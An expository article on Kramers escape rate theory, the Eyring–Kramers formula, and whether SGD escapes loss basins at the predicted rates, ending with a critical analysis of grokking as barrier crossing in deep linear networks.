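# Kramers escape rate theory and sudden transitions in neural network training

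## How long does a noisy particle stay in a well?

Kramers escape rate theory, from statistical physics, gives the average time a randomly shaken particle stays in a dip of an energy landscape before it escapes over the rim. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Kramers developed it as a model of chemical reactions in *Brownian Motion in a Field of Force and the Diffusion Model* (1940). The particle's position represents the arrangement of a molecule, the dip represents the molecule's unreacted state, and heat causes the shaking.

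Neural network researchers adopted the theory because training resembles the motion of a noisy particle in a well. The usual training algorithm moves a network's adjustable numbers downhill on an error surface, with some randomness at every step, and some networks show no visible change for thousands of steps and then improve abruptly. If the resemblance holds in detail, researchers can use Kramers' formula to calculate a waiting time from the shape of the surface and the amount of randomness. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, give another reason to study this time, which comes from AI safety. Two regions of the surface can have equally low error on the training data but contain networks that behave differently in new situations, so the time to cross between them is also how long a learned behaviour lasts if training continues.

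### From training to a particle in a landscape

We write x for the list of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss L(x) measures how badly the network does on average over its training examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient ∇L, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate η scales the size of the step. The full gradient is slow to compute on a large data set, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it at each step from a new, small random batch of examples. The estimate is correct on average, but its error varies from step to step.

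Wang and Zhu lay out the usual route from there to physics. Suppose the error in the gradient is Gaussian, with the same variance σ² in every direction and at every point of parameter space, and suppose the learning rate is small. SGD then follows, to a good approximation, the equation

dx = −∇L(x) dt + √(2ε) dW, with ε = ησ²/2.

W is Brownian motion, like the random movement of a pollen grain in water, and one unit of the time t corresponds to 1/η training steps. This is Langevin dynamics, which combines downhill motion with random Gaussian kicks of fixed strength, the same in every direction. The number ε acts as the temperature. Since σ² is inversely proportional to batch size, the effective temperature of SGD is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review of the field, likewise says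 that a higher learning rate or a smaller batch makes barrier crossing easier, and that lowering the learning rate late in training resembles freezing. The analogy is limited because the gradient noise of real networks is neither uniform nor equal in all directions.

In physics, a potential V is a function whose downhill slope gives the force on a particle. In training, the loss takes that role. A well is the region around a local minimum from which every downhill path leads to that minimum. The lowest pass between two wells is normally a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero and the surface falls in at least one direction and rises in the others. The barrier height is V at the lowest pass minus V at the bottom of the well. A particle in a well is in a metastable state if small disturbances leave it there but a rare large fluctuation eventually carries it out.

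### What Kramers worked out

Chemists had half the answer by the 1880s. Van 't Hoff in 1884 and Arrhenius in 1889 described reaction rates that depend exponentially on inverse temperature. In terms of time, the Arrhenius law reads

mean escape time = C · exp(barrier height / temperature).

The standard review, *Reaction-rate theory* (Hänggi, Talkner and Borkovec, 1990), notes that Arrhenius credited the equation to Van 't Hoff and that his original paper contains no Arrhenius plots. According to *Reaction rate theory* (Pollak and Talkner, 2005), Arrhenius contributed the idea behind the equation. While studying how acids break down sugar, he proposed that a small, strongly temperature-dependent share of the sugar is in an "activated" state and that only this share reacts.

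The law does not specify the prefactor C. In 1935 Henry Eyring proposed a way to calculate it, now known as transition-state theory, which assumes that molecules at the top of the barrier are in thermal equilibrium with those in the well. Kramers wanted to know when that assumption is safe. He modeled a particle of unit mass moving along a line, in a well separated by a barrier from a lower well. The surrounding medium slows the particle by friction and jostles it at random. Both effects come from the same collisions, so more friction also means stronger jostling.

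With strong friction, the particle loses its velocity almost at once and its position simply diffuses. Writing ω₀ for the angular frequency at which it would oscillate at the bottom of the well, ω₁ for the corresponding number at the barrier top, γ for the friction, ΔV for the barrier height and ε for the temperature, the escape rate is

k = (ω₀ω₁ / 2πγ) · exp(−ΔV/ε).

More friction slows escape here, because a particle that reaches the top of the barrier moves back and forth across it and often returns to the well it started in.

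When friction is weak, the escape rate rises with friction instead of falling. The particle swings back and forth in the well almost freely, and it exchanges energy with the medium so slowly that it seldom gains enough to cross the barrier. Kramers found a rate of about γ(ΔV/ε) · exp(−ΔV/ε) in this regime. The change from one regime to the other occurs where γ/ω₀ is near ε/ΔV. Kramers estimated that transition-state theory is accurate to within about 10 per cent over a wide range of intermediate friction. He could not find one formula for all values of the friction, and physicists solved this "turnover problem" only in the 1980s.

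Plain SGD belongs with strong friction, the overdamped case. Its update contains no velocity. Each step depends on the gradient at the current parameters and on the current batch, and nothing carries over from the step before, just as the speed of a bead in syrup depends only on the force now acting on it. (SGD with momentum does carry a velocity along, and so sits closer to Kramers' cases of finite friction.)

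### The escape time in one dimension

For an overdamped particle on a line, a short calculation gives the escape time. Let a be the bottom of the starting well, s the top of the barrier to its left, and b a point beyond the barrier in the next well. Let T(x) be the mean first-passage time, the average time a particle starting at x takes to first reach b.

In a short interval dt the particle drifts by −V′(x)dt, and the noise spreads its position with variance 2ε dt. Averaged over where it lands, the time still to go must equal T(x) minus the dt already spent. Expanding T to second order around x turns this bookkeeping into a differential equation:

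ε T″(x) − V′(x) T′(x) = −1, with T(b) = 0.

Multiply both sides by exp(−V/ε)/ε, and the left side becomes the derivative of T′ · exp(−V/ε). Integrating twice gives the formula from which Berglund (2013), in *Kramers’ Law*, obtains the escape time:

T(a) = (1/ε) ∫ dz exp(V(z)/ε) ∫ dy exp(−V(y)/ε),

where z runs from b to a, and y runs from z to infinity. Up to this point the calculation is exact.

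The approximation is Laplace's method. When ε is small, exp(V(z)/ε) has a very sharp peak at the barrier top and is negligible elsewhere, so one can replace V near s by a parabola and do the resulting Gaussian integral. The same goes for exp(−V(y)/ε) at the bottom of the well. The two pieces are

barrier: √(2πε / |V″(s)|) · exp(V(s)/ε)

well: √(2πε / V″(a)) · exp(−V(a)/ε).

Multiply them, divide by ε, and the powers of ε outside the exponential cancel:

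T ≈ 2π / √(V″(a) |V″(s)|) · exp(ΔV/ε).

This is Kramers' strong-friction result, written as a time instead of a rate, with the friction absorbed into the unit of time. The wait is longer when either curvature is small, because the particle has more room to wander in a wide, shallow-sided well and can move back and forth over a longer stretch on a flat barrier top. T does not depend on the starting point, since a particle released anywhere in the well slides to the bottom in a time negligible compared with T.

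On average, a particle takes half as long to first reach the barrier top as it does to complete a crossing, because from the top it falls back about as often as it goes over. Comparing a measured escape time with the formula therefore requires counting completed crossings or correcting for the factor of two.

### Many dimensions

A network has far more than one parameter, and the lowest pass is now the best that any route can do. Take the highest point along each path between the two wells, and choose the path on which that highest point is lowest. With a single saddle there, the Eyring–Kramers formula gives

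T ≈ (2π / |λ₋|) · √(|det H(s)| / det H(a)) · exp(ΔV/ε).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of V. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of V along the principal directions, and its determinant is the product of those curvatures. λ₋ is the only negative curvature at the saddle, along the direction that leads down into both wells.

The exponential is the Arrhenius law again and depends only on the barrier's height. A smaller determinant of H(a) means a wider well across all directions combined, which holds the particle longer. At the saddle, greater width in the directions where the surface rises, which Berglund calls a "broader mountain pass", shortens the wait. A small curvature along the escape direction lengthens it, as in one dimension.

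The prefactor is a modest number in one dimension, but it can be far from modest in many dimensions. If a pass is 10 per cent flatter than the well in each of 100 directions, the square root of the ratio of determinants picks up a factor of 0.9⁵⁰, and the particle escapes nearly 200 times faster than the barrier height and the remaining curvatures would suggest. The height of a barrier in a network's loss is therefore not enough to predict an escape time, even if every other assumption holds.

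In landscapes with more than two wells, rare detours can dominate the mean time to reach the deepest well. Berglund gives the example of a particle that starts in a shallow well with two deeper neighbours. It nearly always goes straight to the deepest well, but very occasionally it falls into the other neighbour and stays there for a very long time. Similarly, a few very slow training runs can dominate an average and hide how quickly most runs make the transition.

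### The proof and its conditions

From the 1970s, Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell used large-deviation theory to derive the exponent rigorously, but their method does not determine the prefactor. *Metastability in reversible diffusion processes I* (Bovier, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2004) gave the first proof of the complete formula in more than one dimension. It treats the two wells as the plates of an electrical capacitor. The mean escape time equals the equilibrium weight of the starting well divided by the capacity between the plates, and the proof bounds this capacity tightly from above and below using only the neighbourhood of the saddle. The formula's relative error shrinks roughly as √ε as the temperature ε goes to zero.

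The theorem rests on four conditions that matter for neural networks:

- The noise is weak compared with the barrier. The formula is exact only in the limit, and Kramers already asked for a barrier about five times the temperature, below which "escape" has no clear meaning.
- The force is the gradient of a potential. Without that, an Arrhenius law survives with a different quantity in place of the barrier height, but the prefactor can behave quite differently. Berglund discusses systems in which it does not even settle to a limit as the noise vanishes.
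- The noise has the same strength in every direction and everywhere.
- The bottom of the well and the saddle are quadratic, with no direction of zero curvature. A flat direction puts a zero into one of the determinants, and the formula returns zero or infinity. Degenerate wells, which are common in neural networks, need the modified formula that Wang and Zhu derived.

A researcher can adjust only the first of these by lowering the learning rate. The other three are properties of the algorithm and the loss surface.

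### A worked example

Take the double well V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2. Its minima are at x = −1 and x = 1, where V = −0.25, and its barrier top is at 0, where V = 0. The barrier height is 0.25. The second derivative is 3x² − 1, so the curvature is 2 at each minimum and −1 at the top, and the prefactor is 2π/√2 ≈ 4.44. A particle that starts at 1 reaches the other well after a mean time of

T ≈ 4.44 · exp(0.25/ε).

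The wait is about 660 time units at ε = 0.05 and about 98,000 at ε = 0.025. This halving of the temperature makes the wait almost 150 times longer, and a second halving would bring it to about two billion time units.

The exact double integral, evaluated numerically with the finishing line at −1, gives a mean escape time of about 730 at ε = 0.05, so Kramers' formula is about 10 per cent too low. At ε = 0.025 it is about 4 per cent too low. At ε = 0.05 the temperature is one fifth of the barrier height, which is the limit Kramers set. *Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning* (2026) uses a one-dimensional double well with about the same ratio of temperature to barrier height as a toy model of learning, and Kramers' formula approximately describes the simulated escapes there too.

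### Sudden in one run, smooth in the average

The particle spends almost all of the 660 time units waiting in the well. Hänggi and colleagues reproduce a recording from a double well with minima at ±1, in which the position jitters around one minimum for a long time, flips quickly to the other, and jitters there. For molecules that fold and unfold, *Realistic Transition Paths for Large Biomolecular Systems* (2025) reports that the total time grows as the exponential of barrier height over temperature, while the crossing time grows only as the logarithm of that ratio. In the worked example, lowering ε from 0.05 to 0.025 raises the logarithm from 1.6 to 2.3 but makes the wait 150 times as long. According to *Generating Transition Paths by Langevin Bridges* (2011), experiments on single molecules can measure the waiting time, but the crossing is too short to resolve.

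Averaging over many runs hides the sudden crossing seen in a single run, because each particle crosses at a random time. For weak noise, the share of particles that have not yet crossed by time t is close to exp(−t/T). With T = 660, about 5 per cent have crossed by t = 34 and half by t = 460, while 5 per cent have still not crossed at t = 1,980. The share that has crossed therefore rises in a smooth curve, steepest at the start. A researcher who trains a hundred networks and plots only their mean test score could miss a sudden jump in every one, so checking whether a transition is abrupt requires looking at individual runs.

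### Four signatures

Sudden improvement alone is weak evidence for barrier crossing, since many smooth processes also change abruptly. Kramers' theory implies more than sudden improvement, and four of its consequences can be tested in a training experiment.

The logarithm of the mean escape time should be linear in the inverse temperature. To test this for SGD, one can vary the learning rate η or the batch size and plot log escape time against batch size divided by learning rate, as *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) does. The slope gives the barrier height, up to the constant that links learning rate and batch size to temperature. The temperatures have to span a wide range, because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a narrow one. One unit of time in the theory corresponds to 1/η training steps, so an experimenter who varies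 the learning rate has to multiply the number of steps by η before taking the logarithm.

Waiting times across repeated runs should follow an exponential distribution, with a standard deviation equal to the mean. Pollak and Talkner explain that the particle loses all memory of how it got into the well during its many failed attempts to escape. In *Metastability in reversible diffusion processes II*, Bovier, Gayrard and Klein (2005) supplied the spectral estimates behind a rigorous version of the law. Testing for an exponential distribution requires many runs that start in the same well at the same temperature, and finding one does not establish the rest of the theory. In *Nonequilibrium statistics of barrier crossings with competing pathways*, Ahmad, Savel'ev and colleagues (2025) studied a system out of equilibrium with a short route over a high barrier and a long route over a low one. Arrival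 times were exponential over most of the range, but they warn against inferring barrier heights from the observed rates in such systems.

A particle should make no progress towards escape while it waits. The parameters fluctuate around the bottom of the well, and a particle that has waited 600 time units is no nearer to escape than one that has just settled in. To test this, one can save a network halfway through a plateau and restart copies of it with fresh random batches. Their remaining waits should have the same distribution as those of networks that have just reached the plateau. If some internal quantity instead moves steadily towards its final value while the test score stays flat, the network is drifting along a slope, and the length of the plateau depends on that slope rather than on a barrier.

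Without noise (ε = 0), the particle should roll to the bottom of its well and stay there. The equivalent test in training is to take a network on its plateau and switch to gradient descent on the full data set, with every other source of randomness turned off. The learning rate has to be small, because a large step can jump a narrow barrier even without noise. If the network still improves suddenly at the expected time, gradient noise did not carry it over a barrier.

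## Does SGD leave a loss basin at the rate Kramers predicts?

SGD generally does not leave a loss basin at the rate Kramers predicts, because it violates the Eyring–Kramers formula's assumptions of continuous motion and uniform Gaussian noise. Theorists have relaxed these assumptions one at a time, and each change gives a different escape law. In one of these laws, the escape rate does not depend on the barrier's height.

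### From minibatches to a temperature

Each training example has its own gradient. Write C for the covariance matrix of these gradients across the training set. SGD averages the gradients of B examples, so the error in its estimate has covariance C/B, as long as the batch is small compared with the data set. One step multiplies the error by η and therefore adds a random displacement with covariance η²C/B. A step takes η units of time, which makes the spread per unit time ηC/B. Langevin dynamics at temperature ε spreads by 2ε per unit time in every direction, so the counterpart of ε for SGD is the matrix

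D = (η/2B) · C.

If C had the same value c in every direction and at every point, D would reduce to a single effective temperature, ε = ηc/2B.

Treating SGD as a diffusion also assumes that the error is roughly Gaussian. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020) checked this in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, using a small network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The size of the error varied from batch to batch much as Gaussian noise would, at least for batches of more than 16 examples.

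### Noise that follows the curvature

C is far from uniform. Near a minimum the average gradient is close to zero, so C is approximately the average outer product of each example's gradient with itself. This matrix is called the Fisher information, and near a good fit it approximates the Hessian H, so D ≈ (η/2B) · H. In pretrained networks, Xie and colleagues found a correlation of up to 0.999 between the entries of C and H.

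A direction with curvature h now has its own temperature, ηh/2B, so steep directions are hotter than flat ones. Let h_a be the curvature at the bottom of the well along the escape direction, h_s the negative curvature at the saddle, and ΔL the barrier height. The calculation assigns a share p of the climb to the temperature at the bottom and the rest to the temperature at the saddle. The mean escape time becomes

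T ≈ (2π / |h_s|) · exp[ (2BΔL/η) · ( p/h_a + (1 − p)/|h_s| ) ].

The value of p lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the path.

The curvature of the well, h_a, appears in the exponent of this formula, whereas in Kramers' formula it appears only in the prefactor. With B = 100, η = 0.1, ΔL = 0.01 and p = 1/2, raising h_a from 2 to 4 makes the network escape about 12 times sooner. With uniform noise in one dimension, it would escape only 1.4 times sooner. Increasing the batch size to 200 raises the factor of 12 to about 150. In this sense SGD leaves sharp minima exponentially faster than flat ones. Xie and colleagues used this result to explain why training with large batches tends to get stuck in sharp minima.

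The determinants in the Eyring–Kramers formula also disappear. The noise is stronger in steeper directions, which cancels the effect of the steepness, so the parameters spread equally far in all directions. A pass that is slightly flatter than the well in 100 directions therefore no longer speeds up escape.

The evidence for the formula is strong on a test function and weaker on networks. On a ten-dimensional function with known minima and saddles, the predicted straight lines fitted the simulated escapes with correlations above 0.99. For networks, Xie and colleagues trained small models on four data sets and repeated each escape 100 times. The logarithm of the escape time again rose linearly with the batch size B and with the inverse learning rate 1/η, and fell with sharpness as predicted. But they could not locate the wells, so they counted a network as escaped once any parameter had moved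 more than 0.05 from its starting value. SGD could meet this criterion in a quadratic bowl, which has no barrier to cross. With curvature-aligned noise, the time to leave a box of half-width r in such a bowl grows as exp(Br²/η), which gives the same dependence on batch size and learning rate. If the box shrinks as the bowl gets sharper, as it did in their experiments, the dependence on sharpness is also the same. The network experiments therefore support the noise model more than they support barrier crossing.

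### Noise that shrinks with the loss

The curvature-aligned formula still treats the noise at a given place as independent of how well the network fits the data. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, dropped that assumption for the squared loss, where an example's loss is half the square of the network's error on it. The gradient for one example is then the error times the gradient of the network's output. Multiplied by itself, it gives twice the example's loss times the squared output gradient. If the two factors are uncorrelated across examples, the average is C ≈ 2L · H, and in one dimension

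D(x) = ηhL(x)/B,

where h is the curvature at the minimum. The noise strength is now proportional to the loss.

Kramers' first-passage calculation still works with this D. The mean time T(x) to reach a point beyond the barrier satisfies

D(x) T″(x) − L′(x) T′(x) = −1.

Write β = B/(ηh). Multiplying both sides by L^(−β)/D turns the left side into the derivative of T′ · L^(−β), and integrating twice gives

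T(a) = β ∫ dz L(z)^β ∫ dy L(y)^(−β−1),

with the same limits as in the case of constant noise. Powers of the loss have replaced the exponentials. When β is large, L(z)^β still has a sharp peak at the barrier top s, and L(y)^(−β−1) has one at the bottom of the well a, so Laplace's method applies as before:

barrier: L(s)^β · √(2πL(s) / β|h_s|)

well: L(a)^(−β−1) · √(2πL(a) / βh_a).

Multiplying the pieces together, with the factor β in front, gives

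T ≈ 2π / √(h_a|h_s|) · [L(s)/L(a)]^(β + 1/2).

The wait now depends on the ratio of the two losses and no longer on their difference. For two wells with the same curvatures, a barrier height of 0.1 and β = 10, the last factor is about 1,400 if the loss rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and about 86 billion if it rises from 0.01 to 0.11. The network therefore stays far longer in the well that fits the data better, even though the barriers are the same height.

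With n strongly curved directions, the exponent becomes β + 1 − n/2. Each additional strongly curved direction makes escape easier, and above n = 2(β + 1) SGD cannot stay in the minimum. Mori and colleagues took this as a reason SGD ends up in minima with few such directions.

They tested the noise model and the escape law separately. In a fully connected network and a convolutional one trained with squared loss, the noise strength was close to proportional to the loss late in training. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the proportionality was rougher, and at very small losses the noise fell as the square of the loss. To test the escape law, they trained a network with ten hidden units to tell odd digits from even ones until its loss settled near 0.035. They then changed the learning rate and batch size and measured how long the loss took to first exceed a chosen multiple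 of that value, averaging over 100 runs. The times followed power laws whose slopes matched the theory with n = 9. They chose that value to fit the data, and inspection of the Hessian had suggested about 10. These experiments timed a climb to a given loss, not the crossing of a barrier. One of the models they used, linear regression, has a single basin and therefore no barrier to cross.

Minibatch noise cannot carry SGD out of a minimum where the network fits every training example exactly under the squared loss, however low the barrier, and showing this requires none of these approximations. Every example's gradient is zero there, and so is the gradient of every possible batch, so SGD stops moving at any learning rate and batch size. The Arrhenius law with a fixed temperature instead predicts a finite wait. Under cross-entropy, the loss never quite reaches zero, so the noise shrinks but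 does not vanish. Other sources of randomness, such as deliberately corrupted labels, can keep the network moving, and a penalty on large weights shifts the minimum to a point where the fit is no longer exact. Anyone who attributes a late transition to minibatch noise therefore has to explain where the noise comes from once the network has fitted its training data.

### Steps of finite size

The diffusion picture also assumes an infinitely small learning rate. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2021), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, worked with the actual steps. In a quadratic well of curvature h, one step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh and adds noise of variance η²σ². The spread stays constant when

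variance = (1 − ηh)² · variance + η²σ², so variance = ησ² / [h(2 − ηh)].

For learning rate η, curvature h and gradient noise variance σ², the continuous theory predicts that the weights vary around the minimum with variance ησ²/(2h). The variance under real SGD is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − ηh/2), as if the temperature at the bottom of the well were higher. This factor is 2 at ηh = 1 and infinite at ηh = 2. Above ηh = 2, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, so the network leaves the basin even without noise.

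In the escape formula for curvature-aligned noise, the finite-step correction multiplies the term p/h_a by (1 − ηh_a/2) and also changes the prefactor. Liu and colleagues tested the correction by multiplying the whole loss by a constant r. This scales barrier height and curvature together, so the continuous theory predicts that the escape rate divided by the saddle's curvature stays constant. In their simulations this ratio rose with r, as the finite-step theory predicts. The predicted curve matched the data only after they multiplied it by a fitted constant, so the test confirms the trend but not the absolute rate. The correction matters most in sharp wells at high learning rates, where the continuous formula overestimates the escape time.

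### Rare large kicks

Gaussian noise almost never produces a kick many times its usual size, so the particle needs an unlikely run of small kicks to climb out. If the noise is heavy-tailed, so that the probability of a kick larger than z falls only as z^(−α), one large kick can be enough. SGD scales every kick by η, so the chance that a single step covers the distance r from the minimum to the edge of the well is roughly (η/r)^α, and the wait is roughly (r/η)^α steps. The wait doesn't depend on the barrier's height, because the particle jumps past the barrier instead of climbing it.

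Wang and Rhee (2025), in *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape*, extended this picture to many dimensions and to gradient clipping, a common safeguard that caps the length of each step. Under a cap, leaving a wide well takes several large jumps. If J is the smallest number that suffices, the wait is of the order of

1 / η^(J(α−1)+1) steps.

The exponent depends on how often large jumps occur, which is at a rate of about η^α per step. Each jump after the first must come within the roughly 1/η steps the particle takes to slide back to the bottom, so each one multiplies the escape rate by η^(α−1). With α = 1.5, halving the learning rate multiplies the wait by 2.8 for a one-jump well and by 4 for a two-jump well. In the double well with Gaussian noise, halving the temperature multiplied it by almost 150. As η shrinks, clipped heavy-tailed SGD spends nearly all its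 time in the wells with the largest J, which are the widest.

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary minibatch noise has heavy tails. Şimşekli and colleagues argued in 2019 that it does. Xie and colleagues objected that this analysis pooled the noise across a network's parameters, which mixes directions with very different noise strengths, and that the tails looked Gaussian when measured across batches. Wang and Rhee cite several mechanisms that could produce heavy tails, but they added heavy-tailed noise in their own training experiments. Their results therefore show how such noise would affect a network, but not how much of it plain SGD has.

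Heavier-tailed noise shortens the time a run is sure to stay in its starting well. Dudukalov, Logachov and colleagues (2025) proved this for SGD in one dimension in *Convergence, Sticking and Escape*. If the noise has finite variance, a run settles at the bottom of its starting well and is still there after any number of steps far below 1/η², where η is the learning rate. If the noise has a tail index α between 1 and 2, the limit drops to about 1/η^α. At a learning rate of 0.001 and α = 1.5, the two limits are on the order of 1,000,000 and 30,000 steps.

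### When networks change valleys

All four laws treat the well as fixed while the network is in it. In *Transient Learning Dynamics Drive Escape from Sharp Valleys in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues studied training, when the surface under the network keeps changing. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 1,000 MNIST images, always from the same starting parameters, with learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1 and batches from 10 images to the full 1,000. They ran each setting 20 times.

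The trained networks fell into separate clusters, which Yang and colleagues call valleys, meaning wells with steep walls and a nearly flat floor. They compared networks by measuring the overlap between the test images each misclassified. Noisier settings produced more varied networks, flatter minima and better test accuracy.

Yang and colleagues wanted to find out when a training run moves from one valley to another. They trained a network with a batch size of 50 and a learning rate of 0.05, then branched off from various points in that run using gradient descent on all 1,000 images. This removes the noise, so each branch descends into the valley the network is already in. Branches from step 20 ended in sharp minima with high test loss. Later branches ended in flatter minima with lower test loss, so the noisy run had changed valleys in between. They call the point when the training loss falls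 below 0.1 the freezing time. Almost all the changes happened before it, and branches started after it all ended in nearly the same solution. Stronger noise delayed freezing.

They explain freezing with a model of two valleys that split from a common slope. As the network moves downhill, the barrier between the valleys rises from zero towards a fixed height, and both valleys get flatter, which weakens the curvature-aligned noise. Early on, the network hops between the valleys faster than it descends. Later, the Kramers escape time exceeds the time left, and the network stays in the valley it occupies. The model also explains why noisier runs end in the flatter valley more often, even though more noise weakens the bias towards that valley at any fixed point on the slope. Noisier runs freeze later, further down, where the bias is stronger. When one valley is twice as flat as the other, quadrupling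 the noise halves the odds of ending in the sharp one.

The branching experiment is good evidence that minibatch noise decides which solution a network reaches, but weaker evidence for Kramers escape. If a network is on a slope that splits into separate valleys further down, a small sideways push can change which valley it reaches, without a barrier crossing or a long wait. Yang and colleagues timed the end of the exploratory phase, but the time a network spends in any one valley has not been measured. In their model, the barrier grows throughout training, so the escape rate falls and waiting times would not follow the exponential distribution of a fixed well. Their timing also makes it harder to explain late transitions as Kramers escape, because the network stopped changing valleys just as it was coming to fit its training data.

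### Straight lines and curved paths

Yang and colleagues measured barriers by recording the highest loss along a straight line between the weights of two trained networks. Networks that made similar mistakes had almost no barrier between them, while dissimilar networks had a pronounced one. Kramers' theory uses the barrier height at the lowest pass between two basins. A curved path can cross at a lower loss than the straight line does, so these measurements are upper limits on that height.

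Curved paths can be much lower. According to Xie and colleagues, Draxler and colleagues found in 2018 that paths of essentially constant loss connect the minima of deep networks, as do other paths that cross high saddles. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* cites Nguyen's proof that, in networks with piecewise-linear units and far more parameters than they need, the set of parameters with loss below any given level is connected. These networks therefore never have to climb to reach a global minimum, and the barrier height is zero everywhere. The proof doesn't cover networks of ordinary size, and some small networks do have bad local minima.

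A low path out of a basin helps only if SGD can follow it. Curvature-aligned noise is close to zero in flat directions, so Xie and colleagues argued that SGD barely moves along flat paths and leaves over saddles instead. If they are right, the barrier SGD must cross can be higher than the lowest pass, and measuring it requires knowing which route SGD takes. Uniform noise would move a network along a flat path, but slowly, and the time to diffuse a given distance would grow in proportion to the inverse temperature rather than exponentially. None of the experiments on these four laws followed a network over an identified saddle and compared the escape time with a prediction. The closest is an Arrhenius measurement in deep linear networks, made to explain grokking.

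Training can also stall where there is no barrier. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies tree tensor networks, simplified models that combine their inputs by multiplication along the branches of a tree. It proves that, for any target such a model can represent, a path leads from every imperfect solution to a lower loss without ever rising. Some of those targets are still very hard to learn, including parity, which is whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd. For n bits, a half-learned solution sits at a saddle so flat that moving a small distance δ away lowers the loss by at most about δ^(n/2), which is around 10^(-10) for 20 bits and δ = 0.1. Gradient descent can spend a very long time near such a point and then improve quickly once it gets away, so its loss curve would look much like one produced by escape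 over a barrier.

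## Is grokking the crossing of a barrier?

Grokking need not involve crossing a barrier, and in the best-studied cases it probably doesn't. Networks grok on modular arithmetic even when every training step uses the whole training set, so minibatch noise cannot be causing the transition in those runs. The strongest experiment in favour of barrier crossing started its networks inside a trap, and the reported barrier does not follow from the paper's equations.

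Power and colleagues discovered grokking in 2022 in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic. In a typical task, the network receives two numbers a and b and must output the remainder of a + b after division by a prime p. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) used p = 67 and trained on half of the possible pairs. Training accuracy soon reached nearly 100 per cent, while accuracy on the other half stayed near the 1.5 per cent expected from guessing. Much later, with training accuracy unchanged, test accuracy climbed abruptly to nearly 100 per cent.

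Some researchers interpret grokking as the crossing of a barrier because the grokking curve looks like the recorded path of a particle in a double well. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) describes grokking as escape from a metastable regime because a measure of curvature grows during the plateau until the network generalises. But a particle makes no progress before it crosses a fixed barrier, so the steady growth of this measure is a reason to doubt the interpretation.

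### How weight decay can build a trap

Ibrahim Talha Ersoy and Karoline Wiesner make a more detailed case in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*. They use deep linear networks, which only multiply the input by a series of weight matrices. These networks can learn only linear relationships, but their loss surface can be worked out exactly. The network in their experiments has three layers and two features to learn, with strengths 0.9 and 0.8.

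The trap comes from weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Let β be the strength of the penalty and c the strength of a feature, and suppose each of the three layers carries the feature with the same weight w. The network then reproduces the feature with strength w³, and the feature's share of the loss is

ℓ(w) = ½(w³ − c)² + (3β/2)w².

When w is small, learning the feature reduces the error by about cw³ but adds (3β/2)w² to the penalty. Near zero the added penalty is larger than the reduction in error, so w = 0 is always a local minimum. If β is not too large, there is a second minimum at larger w, where the network has learned the feature. In a two-layer network, the reduction in error and the penalty both grow as w², so the unlearned and learned minima never coexist.

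Ersoy and Wiesner trained the network at β = 0.32 from three starting conditions, with 50 random seeds each:

- From random weights, it learned both features in about 10 epochs, or passes through the training data.
- To trap it with one feature, they first trained it at β = 0.361, where the weaker feature cannot survive, and then lowered β to 0.32. It stayed in that state for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned the second feature.
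- To trap it with no features, they started from β = 0.43. It took more than 7,000 epochs to learn the first feature and more than 10,000 in total.

Training and test error fell together in these runs because the data were plentiful. To separate them, Ersoy and Wiesner trained on only 25 examples at β = 0.0025, starting from the one-feature state. Test error stayed well above training error for about 1,500 epochs and then dropped sharply toward it.

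They also tested the Arrhenius law by measuring the escape time from the one-feature state at five learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.005, averaging 50 runs at each. The logarithm of the escape time was close to linear in batch size divided by learning rate (R² = 0.991), and the slope gave a barrier height of 0.15 ± 0.05.

### Problems with the escape interpretation

Ordinary grokking experiments start from random weights, but in this study runs that started from random weights did not get trapped. Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that a network with many features could learn some and stall on the rest, which would look like memorisation, but their experiments do not show this. They point to similar transitions in nonlinear networks as β changes, but give no escape times.

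The Arrhenius test varied only the learning rate, which also controls how fast a network reduces its loss. Ersoy and Wiesner plotted the time in epochs without multiplying by the learning rate, so part of the slope is unrelated to noise. A process with no barrier, whose duration is proportional to 1/η, would give R² ≈ 0.91 at the same five learning rates. Varying the batch size would have been a cleaner test, since it changes the noise but not the speed of descent.

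There is a more serious problem with the barrier. For the weaker feature, c = 0.8, the paper places the saddle at w³ ≈ 0.41 and gives a barrier height of about 0.003. Setting the slope of ℓ to zero gives

w³ − c + β/w = 0.

At β = 0.32 this equation has two positive solutions, and neither is at w³ = 0.41. Substituting them into ℓ gives:

| State of the weaker feature | w | w³ | Loss above the trap |
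|---|---|---|---|
| Not learned (the trap) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Saddle | 0.452 | 0.0925 | 0.0285 |
| Learned | 0.700 | 0.343 | 0.0196 |

The barrier is therefore about 0.028, roughly ten times the stated height. The table also shows that the network has a higher loss after learning the feature than it had in the trap, and the barrier to falling back is only 0.009. The two states have equal loss when w³ = c/2, which happens at β = (c/2)^(4/3) ≈ 0.295. At β = 0.32 the supposed trap has the lowest loss, and a particle obeying Langevin dynamics would spend most of its time there.

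One formula in the paper omits the factor of 3 in the penalty, but the experiments support including it. With the factor, the two features should disappear at β = 0.351 and 0.411, and Ersoy and Wiesner observed them disappear at 0.36 and 0.42.

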